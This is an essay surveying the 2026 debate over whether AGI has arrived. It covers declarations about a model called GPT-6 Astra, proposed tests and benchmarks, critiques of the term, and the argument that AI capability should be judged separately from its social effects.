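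Several philosophers found these answers too quick when they discussed the article under the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in a new situation and pursuing them adaptively. The oracle example doesn't rebut this, because he would deny that an oracle is *generally* intelligent. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues change their definition. They start from the tasks humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require those that involve moving about. They could fix this by excluding physical tasks from the start, as the Google DeepMind levels do, but then the "reasonable standards" in their conclusion would depend partly on their choice of definition.

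Tim Maudlin attacked the third premise with the example of an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that merely looked up its replies in the table would pass any test taken at a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin grants that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but the example only has to show that a machine can reply sensibly without being intelligent. He adds that when we credit other people with intelligence, we also know that they are people and probably produce their answers much as we do, whereas we don't know that a computer does.

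Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call this a prescriptive objection. It seems to succeed against any *definition* of intelligence in terms of behaviour. It is weaker against treating behaviour as *evidence* of intelligence, because language models are not look-up tables of that kind and something has to explain how they solve problems that are new to them. Maudlin would reply that something other than intelligence could explain it.

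Another reply, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, appeared in *Nature* itself. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and colleagues of mistaking success on tests for flexibility in the world. It describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently. The paper also cites medical models that stay accurate when key inputs are missing, which suggests that they were not using those inputs. The same models become unstable after small changes to the cases.

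This is better evidence than most in the dispute because it shows what a test score can hide. However, it all comes from models older than Astra, and researchers would have to repeat the work to know whether it still holds. The accompanying economic figures are less relevant. One, an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, depends partly on how firms use AI.

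They also claim that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, and that economic definitions are a recent attempt to weaken it. That is true of the tradition from Goertzel to Legg and Hutter, but Gubrud, who used the term first, defined it by what machines could replace in factories and armies. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same. Its author thinks the main problem is the question they ask.

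### The public declarations

Most people who have announced AGI have done so more briefly. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen declared that OpenAI's model o3 was AGI, without defining the term, and asked readers how much smarter they had been expecting AGI to be. A few days later Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, suggested the term "jagged AGI" for o3 and its rivals, meaning systems that are superhuman at enough things to change how people work, but unreliable enough that an expert has to check them. This definition is loose but specific enough to dispute. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, later called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI when it ran inside Anthropic's coding tool. Like Cowen, he did not define the term.

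Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has declared twice that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could run a successful technology company, which gave Huang a loose definition of AGI to answer. Huang thought an AI already could, and added, "We've achieved AGI." He then described AI agents that produce an app and soon fail, which falls short of running a company. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) opens with his claim and describes how little agreement there is on what AGI means. Huang had also dismissed the term as effectively meaningless before his second declaration, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

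OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Fortune (2026) notes that an earlier version of the post, since deleted, gave the number as 300,000. The day Huang posted, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

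Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI in these statements, though Brockman has come close elsewhere. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He cared about whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what that user needs, and he didn't mind if it did so by keeping notes. In the spring he had given a more specific standard that somebody could check. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as expecting AGI within a couple of years, still jagged, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

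Marcus replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He obviously does. That is a reason to want a definition from him, though it doesn't make him wrong. (Marcus has a bet of his own on the outcome, for a good deal less money.)

The research firm Forrester published its criteria for AGI in August 2025 and later applied them to Astra in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. During one test, Astra wrote software libraries that nobody had asked for, which Forrester counts as building tools. Astra learned within a session but kept nothing afterwards, and Forrester calls collaboration "the thin leg". It concludes that Astra has reached the first of four stages of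 AGI, which requires a system to be effective in "a specific domain" under close supervision. Forrester was right to set its criteria beforehand, but a system that works in one domain under close supervision sounds a lot like narrow AI, and it is odd to count that as a stage of general intelligence.

### Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has close ties to the research community that adopted the term, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper assesses Astra against the tests proposed since Turing and states that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The table gives some of its findings, with Marcus's own estimate in the last row.

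| Test | What it asks of a system | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a human | None direct; earlier GPT models only |
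| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | None direct; earlier GPT models only |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten | Perhaps one or two, by Marcus's estimate |

These results are hard to sort into passes and failures because none of the four benchmarks has a score at which a system becomes AGI. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the first, found that Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person to finish a level, but warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the ACS, Australia's computing society, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld is also hard to reconcile with Brockman's claim in the spring about almost any task on a computer, unless the benchmark is much harder than ordinary office work.

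Other proposed tests require a body, so a language model can't attempt them without a robot. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of a famous unsolved problem. A different, more capable model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. If AGI means one system with a wide range of abilities, the proof is evidence about that model rather than Astra.

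Only the ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on at the end of 2024 have a clear pass mark. Both men regard success at eight of them as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of a new video game within hours. Some are professional tasks, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases or writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Others require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery.

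At Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that no AI had yet succeeded at any of these tasks as far as he knew, in remarks reposted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. By 6 September he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The most likely two seem to be the video game task and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra therefore falls well short on this test. Nearly everyone alive would also fall short, because three of the tasks require prize-calibre work, which leaves most people only seven.

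### Moving the goalposts

Forrester's analysts accuse Marcus of moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. They say he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then switched to the ten tasks. They have the order wrong, because the tasks are almost a year older than that definition. But the charge of moving the standard has a long history. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop regarding the solution as a sign of intelligence, a pattern known as the AI effect. For example, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, critics attributed its victory to brute force.

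Marcus's record gives the charge some support. In January 2020 he published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. GPT-3 could eventually solve most of them, so he wrote fifteen new ones, and GPT-4 solved most of those. His defence would be that he wanted reliability, not those particular answers, and that it was always easy to find more failures. That is fair as long as somebody says in advance how much reliability would be enough. The ten tasks do that, which counts in their favour even if three of them are unreasonably hard.

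People can also change their minds about intelligence in good faith. The psychologist Anna Ivanova points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that knowing many facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet. Believers in AGI have changed their criteria too. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, most of the field turned to narrower definitions when robotics lagged behind, dropping physical work such as fixing a car.

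Standards for AGI differ widely even among people who have wanted it for decades, as the replies to Astra from two veterans of the field show. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A machine can be at human level without doing anything a human can't, so only the lack of creativity is an objection, and only if creativity is part of what people mean by general intelligence. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. It would be "much more compact than us" and learn better from less. No human meets that standard either, though it may be a fine goal for research.

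### Facts and words

Part of the disagreement is about what Astra can do. Forrester's analysts say that it forgets what it has learned when a session ends, while Brockman thinks that written notes make up for a surprising amount of this. An employer could test this by giving Astra the same job for three months and checking whether it still makes the mistakes it made in the first week. Researchers could also repeat the news-source experiment on Astra to see whether it has learned to withhold judgement.

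Experiments of this kind would not persuade Maudlin, who could accept every result and still ask how the machine had produced it. They also would not settle Story's question of whether motor control belongs in the definition, or Bach's question of whether a slow learner can be intelligent. All three disagree with those who say AGI has arrived about what the term should cover. Once somebody fixes a definition, the question becomes an ordinary factual one, but different definitions can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts about GPT-5. It was not AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it was by that of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, as were much weaker models two years earlier.

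## Whether the word should be dropped or kept

If the answer to "Is this AGI?" changes with the definition, the question may not be worth asking. Several critics want to drop the word, for reasons that don't depend on one another. Some object to AGI as a goal for research. Others say that general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or in people. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has the milder complaint that the word was once useful but no longer is.

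### A poor goal for research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that talk of AGI worsens six "traps", by which they mean obstacles to choosing good research goals. One is the "illusion of consensus". People fall into it when, for example, a reporter repeats a company's claim about AGI without asking what the company means by the term, and readers assume they know.

The paper calls another trap "supercharging bad science". Vague concepts make it easy for researchers to decide after an experiment what the result supports. For instance, one research team had a model that could link objects in a picture to their wider visual context. The team presented this as evidence of "imagination" without showing that the model was doing what people do when they imagine things.

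Researchers fall into the trap of "presuming value-neutrality" when they treat a question about what is desirable as purely technical. An example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a mathematical definition that they present without discussing the social goals built into it.

In a "goal lottery", a goal wins because of luck or incentives instead of merit. Researchers gain money and reputation by topping a popular benchmark, even if it is a poor measure of how a model performs in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that this has happened to Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. The puzzles were meant partly to encourage more varied research, but the attention they received made them another competition for the top score.

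"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for a shortcut that creates more work later. A developer who describes a system as general can put off deciding what it is for until somebody has to test it. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" has no such conditions.

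The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving people and whole disciplines out when choosing goals. Image-recognition software used by Google, Apple and Meta mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after its discovery. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AGI makes exclusion worse because a few rich companies are designing systems meant for everyone.

The examples show that the traps exist, but they are much weaker evidence that AGI is to blame, since the image software was narrow AI and researchers were competing over benchmarks long before most of them took AGI seriously. Comparing groups that pursue AGI with groups that don't would help, but the paper doesn't do this. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term appeared, gives more direct testimony in Scientific American. She remembers "AGI" as a pejorative that divided the field into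 people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on narrow problems. Work on some of those problems, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field advance.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals in highly specific language, pursue many goals by many methods, and give other disciplines and affected communities a say. Supporting many methods could mean spreading computing power more evenly among them. They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They credit Google DeepMind's levels of AGI with separating several disagreements that people usually treat as one, and they admit they can't rule out that such efforts will succeed. But people often want AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the field, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the field shouldn't have one. They also doubt that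 even a careful definition could rid the word of its hype.

If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is even vaguer than AGI, which makes it odd advice from people who want specific language. They would answer that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. Those methods work for a particular tool and particular patients or pupils, but don't tell a whole field what to work on.

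Their argument is also more about the goal than the word. A researcher could give up AGI as a goal and still need a name for what OpenAI says it is building.

### Doubts about general intelligence

A more basic objection is that the word names something that doesn't exist. AI researchers often treat intelligence as a single power to achieve goals, which a system can have in any amount. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says most cognitive scientists would reject this. She says they see intelligence as a complex mixture of general and specialised abilities that are mostly adapted to the conditions in which a species evolved, and that it depends on having a body and living among other people. She thinks that understanding, cooperating with and learning from others probably matters much more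 to a person's success than any individual "optimization power".

She adds that intuitions about intelligence have a poor record. Scholars once predicted that a machine would need human-level general intelligence to win at chess, translate between languages or hold a conversation, and she says they were wrong each time. The chess example is convincing. The conversation example works only if the machines that hold conversations lack general intelligence, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think they have it.

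In Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), Mitchell predicted that people would spend the year trying to redefine AGI "into existence". Three months later, Cowen declared that o3 was AGI, but he did not redefine the term.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems need different abilities, and some of these abilities conflict. Young children's minds are changing fast, which makes them quick, flexible learners but bad at long-term planning. She thinks that machines face similar trade-offs and that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

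The best-known evidence on the other side is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor g, and some think it is a real property of the mind that causes the pattern. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) repeats a standard criticism that many different causes could produce the same correlations. The psychologist Gary Lupyan doubts that the tests measure anything so fixed. He points out that teenagers who pass calculus can do what would have been impossible for people a few hundred years ago, but that this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

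Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also doubts that human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with three other researchers, proposes a replacement for AGI, defined as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill in where humans are incapable. The paper argues that AI should specialise instead of aiming for generality, but a system that can learn anything important is already quite general. The proposal seems to move the generality from what a system can do to what it can learn, much as Chollet did. Somebody must also decide what counts as important.

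Bowen Xu (2024), in *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”*, replied to Mitchell two days after her essay appeared. Xu, a doctoral student who works on AGI at Temple University, says that "general" was meant to set AGI apart from systems built for one subject, and never meant being able to do everything. A system is general in this sense if its way of learning doesn't depend on the subject, so that it can master subjects that are new to it. It may still use specialised knowledge and need a body.

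Lupyan's example of teenagers fits this reading fairly well. Evolution did not prepare anyone for calculus, yet ordinary people learn it. The objection therefore succeeds against the idea of a mind that can do everything, though Goertzel had already conceded that no real intelligence is totally general. It is weaker against the idea of a mind that can learn many things. Mitchell's objection to a single scale is harder to answer for Legg and Hutter, and for anyone who quotes the total score from Hendrycks and colleagues without the profile. Burnell and colleagues avoid it because they give no total.

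### Unstated values

Even if general intelligence exists in Xu's sense, someone still has to decide which abilities count and how much. *Unsocial Intelligence* treats intelligence as what philosophers call a "thick concept", one that both describes and evaluates, such as health. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so anyone who defines intelligence also decides what to approve of.

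Mustafa Suleyman (another co-founder of DeepMind) and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which the choice is easy to see. A system passes if it can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Other choices are less obvious. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels without explaining why, although checking whether a robot has made coffee is no harder than marking an essay. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that language models had achieved the "most important parts" of AGI, evidently ranking arithmetic and accuracy lower, but they didn't say why.

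Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it achieves its goals, whatever the goals are. A different definition would require an agent to be able to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing, and perhaps to refuse a bad one. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart see this as a choice between machines that only obey and machines that can disagree, and they don't think computer scientists should make it alone.

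Even a modest attempt at a common vocabulary can favour one outcome. The stated aim of the driving automation levels, which inspired Morris and colleagues, was to simplify communication. Critics argue that the levels also promoted a single vision of the future of transport, in which automation was the natural next step.

*Unsocial Intelligence* objects that people present choices about how to define intelligence as technical, and that the people most likely to suffer from AI have little say in them. It does not treat this as a reason to stop defining intelligence, and it leaves open whether to discard the term AGI or give it a better meaning. That seems right, because the same argument applies to the word "health", which nobody proposes that doctors drop. It is a good argument for making people state the values behind their definitions.

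### A cloud seen from inside

Toner doesn't object to a word just because it is vague. People manage to use vague words like "love", "justice" and "freedom" because listeners have roughly the right idea. She compares AGI to a cloud of related meanings. In the early 2000s, when AI meant programs that recognised zip codes or filtered spam, the cloud was far away and its exact shape didn't matter. People understood "AGI" to mean something much more capable and much less specialised than those programs, and all the definitions fitted that description.

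She thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud of definitions, past some and well short of others, so the word no longer points in one direction. When somebody says "AGI", one person may think of o3 with some tools, another of an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third of a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. She thinks the problem began as early as 2022 with the original ChatGPT, which was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

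Her argument depends on AI's progress being jagged. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered. Because progress is uneven, AI may meet some definitions years before others. This helps explain how serious people could announce AGI in 2025 while others still thought it was a decade away.

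The vagueness of "AGI" is harmless in some uses. Toner doesn't object to "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who thinks AI will get extremely good extremely soon. She objects when people use "AGI" to predict that everything will change once it arrives (Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it marks any such turning point). In that case she would name the specific development expected to cause the change. For people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go, she suggests "superintelligence". She admits that this term is also vague, though what it describes is further off. By her own reasoning it will become less useful as AI gets closer to it, and one commenter on her post thinks misleading definitions have already appeared.

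She may also judge the years when AGI was far away too favorably. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a grand promise about an indefinite future is almost impossible to check, which lets its promoters keep attracting money and attention. Promoters of a narrowly defined product such as insulin find it harder to recover from failure, because everyone can see what the product was supposed to do. His evidence is statements and documents from the leading promoters of AGI, so it is better evidence of how they talk than of why investors pay. Still, a word can give a useful direction and also make progress in that direction hard to judge.

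### The case for keeping it

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving starts from a similar picture and defends the idea of AGI. He compares it to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, as a destination for someone driving from Chicago. "The Bay Area" is a good enough description when the driver sets out, and disagreement about whether it includes Santa Cruz matters only near the end of the trip. That disagreement doesn't show that the Bay Area isn't a real place or that the driver is still far from it.

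This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AGI was always an empty idea, such as the critic Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote as calling it "a meaningless concept". It doesn't answer Toner, who writes that the idea "had a good run" and was more useful in the past. She and Irving agree that the word gave useful direction when AI was far from AGI, and that its boundaries are causing trouble now because AI has come so close to them. They disagree only about how much that trouble matters.

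That depends partly on how far apart the definitions are. Santa Cruz is less than two hours from San Francisco, a short trip compared with the drive from Chicago. The definitions of AGI may be much more spread out. Agüera y Arcas thinks AI reached AGI with the first language models, while Hassabis thinks it still hasn't. If AI meets the stricter definitions within a couple of years, the disputes of the 2020s will probably look as minor as Irving's comparison suggests. If it takes another twenty, people will have been using one name for milestones that were far apart, and Toner will have been right to ask them to be more specific.

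Whether to keep the term also depends on what people use it for. The Bay Area has no exact boundary, which doesn't matter to a tourist but does matter to a driver who has promised to pay a friend on reaching it.

Another reason to keep the word "AGI" is that it helps engineers, economists and officials who disagree about much else recognise that they are worried, or excited, about roughly the same development. More precise language may not do this better, as it can be just as ambiguous. Toner herself quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who says that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that different people interpret them in massively different ways.

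Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would call this sense of common concern the illusion they warned about. Their criticism is fair if people who share the word then vote on when AGI will arrive, because they would be voting on different questions, but it is weaker if the word only has to bring them together.

### Making each claim state its definition

One compromise is to keep the word but require anyone who makes a claim about AGI to say what they mean by it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, develops this idea without advocating for the word itself. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described "essentially contested concepts" in politics, art and morality. Competent speakers never stop disagreeing about how to apply such concepts, because applying them involves judging as well as describing. Democracy is a standard example. If people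 disagree about what makes a democracy good, learning more facts about a country may not settle whether they should call it truly democratic.

Aguilera Briones claims only that "intelligence" partly fits Gallie's criteria. It is evaluative and complex, people revise it as new cases appear, and rival groups know that the others use it differently. But Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example, and Aguilera Briones doesn't decide whether they do. The human mind is the obvious candidate, although Gopnik would deny that it is an example of general intelligence. Even a partial fit is enough to predict that more evidence about what systems can do won't end the argument by itself.

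People can tolerate a lot of vagueness in the term "AGI" if they need only a shared vocabulary, but not if they need to decide whether a system is AGI. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge such a claim in public until it specifies the definition, the people with whom it compares the system, the tasks, and the rule for certifying the result.

The paper tries this out on an invented but familiar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if performance on those tasks is enough. It fails under Chollet's definition and under that of Hendrycks and colleagues, even though the latter also uses the well-educated adult as its standard. Under OpenAI's 2018 wording, the claim can't be clearly settled without evidence that the systems can replace human workers on a large scale. These judgments rest on evidence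 from 2024 and 2025, so they might differ for newer systems.

Aguilera Briones also proposes recording who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Readers should know if a definition's author profits from it, though that doesn't make the definition false. Huang's announcements supplied none of the four things. Forrester did much better by publishing its criteria first, but it then judged for itself whether they had been met.

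The scheme needs outside examiners, because one person chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and did the scoring, and nobody has checked whether others would reach the same results. Disclosure may also not be enough. *Unsocial Intelligence* cites research on international climate reports, where value judgements are hidden inside technical methods such as carbon accounting. Publishing the methods doesn't help readers who can't work out how a different choice would have changed the results. Similarly, a newspaper reader who learns that a claim about AGI rests on ten equally weighted domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is unlikely to know how other domains or weights would have changed the claim.

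Toner could reply that a claim which meets these requirements no longer needs the word. Adding "AGI" to "GPT-5 scored 57% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues" makes it more exciting but not more informative. A defender could answer that readers learn from the word why anyone ran the test. When a claim's terms are spelled out this fully, the choice is mostly a matter of taste. It matters much more when they aren't, as in nearly all the announcements so far that AGI has arrived.

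## The argument for separating capability from social effects

Suppose a company announces AGI, states its definition, and lets outsiders confirm that its system meets it. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses would have no reason to change their plans, nor governments their policies, because they still wouldn't know how the system would affect the world.

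### From the system to its effects

They reach this conclusion in roughly five steps:

1. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects, such as mass unemployment, an end to scarcity or a loss of human control.
2. To recognise AGI when somebody builds it, they have to define it by properties of the system, because the effects haven't happened yet.
3. The effects depend on much besides the system: which products people make with it, how they reorganise their work around it, and what the law allows.
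4. So there is no level of capability at which the effects begin.
5. AGI is therefore not a milestone, whichever definition a company uses.

The third step matters most, and the evidence for it is mostly historical. When electricity reached factories, the owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and kept the gears and belts. That didn't work. The gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line. According to *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's keynote to machine learning researchers, this took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring. For most of that time, an engineer who measured the generators would have learned very little about when output would rise.

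Narayanan and Kapoor set out the general theory a month before the essay, in a long paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making products, and adoption and diffusion, and they think each stage has its own speed limit. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI might transform the world as much as electricity or the industrial revolutions did, but over decades.

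Many people picture AGI as a milestone like the atomic bomb. Nobody could miss the explosion, and the bomb affected the war almost at once, since it was first used only three weeks after the first test in 1945. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects. They imagine a more competent version of OpenAI's o3 that can find any web page it needs and download and run any program. It would be superhuman at chess because it would download a chess engine, but it couldn't learn a new skill from experience without retraining and would probably fail badly at many real jobs. They think this system would arguably be AGI, yet people could disagree about whether anything momentous had happened, as they did about o3.

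They conclude that a "Manhattan Project for AGI" makes little sense, because its managers couldn't tell when they had finished. They also doubt that being first would matter much. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and a lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive. They would rather governments helped firms make good use of the AI that already exists.

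None of the three kinds of definition provides a usable milestone. Definitions based on a system's internals are too strict, because a jagged system could change the economy long before it resembled a human mind in every respect. Definitions based on benchmarks are too weak, because a system can pass without being useful. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, concerns something that matters, but nobody could know that a system had met it until people had tried the system in most kinds of work, and by then the effects would be well under way. A definition that people can check on the day a system is released reveals little about its effects.

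The fourth step is too strong. A hospital won't let a system read scans alone if it misses half the tumours, so the system needs some level of capability before it can have that effect. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they call capability thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact". They also planned an early warning system to detect when AI agents cross such thresholds in various fields. A more modest and more plausible conclusion is that there are many thresholds in different fields, and that crossing one makes an effect possible but doesn't by itself cause it.

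### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the common fear of AI becoming too capable for humans to control confuses capability with power, which depends on the access people give a system. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both. Writing an extremely good novel is a capability that an examiner could test, while giving people instructions is a matter of power, because it works only if they agree to follow them.

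Two companies could buy the same model and give it different amounts of control. One lets it read the stock records and draft orders, which a clerk then approves. The other lets it spend a million dollars a month without supervision. The model is equally capable at both companies, but a mistake that would waste a few minutes at the first could ruin the second. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep choosing the first arrangement however capable models become. Businesses have their own reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and regulators can give them more where necessary.

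In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also use the distinction to reject the idea that superintelligence would make human labour unnecessary. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. Narayanan compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who decides what goes where but doesn't do the lifting.

Their own chess example shows that capability isn't entirely intrinsic to the system, although they describe it that way. The imagined successor to o3 is superhuman at chess only while it can download a chess engine. Without internet access, it loses some of its power and most of its skill at chess. Burnell and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to decide which tools belong to the system they were testing. The distinction still holds if people say which tools and permissions a system had when they measured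 its capability, and then ask separately what it may do in use.

### Transformative AI

Nine years before this essay, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) used a separate term for AI's effects. Holden Karnofsky wanted to know how many people AI might affect and how deeply, so that his organisation could decide how much attention to give it. Whether a machine had human-like emotions didn't matter for this purpose.

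His first definition of transformative AI, the one that compares it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, refers to nothing but the effect. Because it left so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
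- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main cause of the transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The second definition is a test of capability and cost, so a system could meet it even if every office kept it out. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the second would quite likely meet the first. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that "quite likely" skips over the main problem, which is whether capability leads to social effects.

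His choice of a fixed year is clever, however. Narayanan and Kapoor object that "most economically valuable work" keeps changing, because people move to other tasks as AI makes some cheap. A list of the jobs of 2016 avoids this problem. But a fixed list may stop mattering before a machine can do everything on it. Machines in rich countries would long ago have passed a test based on the jobs of 1800, when most people farmed, yet people there still go to work.

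Karnofsky chose the broader term because AI could change the world without being general. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might still speed up science enormously. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly cautions that the terms "human-level AI" and "AGI" suggest we should be concerned mostly with systems that are human-like or very general.

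People disagree about the meaning of "transformative" too. *Defining unpacking transformative AI* calls the term poorly defined, since some people use it for a change like the one electricity brought, and others only for something on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later published a note just to stress that it meant an extremely large change. Narayanan calls AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", so by Karnofsky's first definition he is predicting transformative AI. He and Kapoor disagree with others about the speed of the change and whether humans will stay in control of it.

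### One prediction taken apart

The typical prediction "We will have AGI by 2030, and it will end most office work" contains at least five claims, though it sounds like a single claim about a machine. It gives no date for the end of office work, so the table supplies one.

| Part | A version somebody could check | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Test performance | By the end of 2030, one system matches the median professional on a stated set of office tasks | Unpublished tasks that judges mark without knowing who did them |
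| Reliability | It does as well in real offices, week after week, and notices its own mistakes | Repeated trials under changing conditions, with a record of every failure and the damage |
| Cost | It costs no more than the employee, including the time people spend checking it | Full accounts from firms that tried both |
| Adoption | By 2035, most offices use it for most of these tasks | Records of who uses it, how often and for what |
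| Employment | By 2035, AI has cut office jobs to less than half their 2026 number | Job statistics that compare early adopters with similar firms that waited |

The first part is the closest to what people usually mean by AGI, and the easiest to misread. Narayanan illustrates this in slides about AI that passes the bar exam, noting that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

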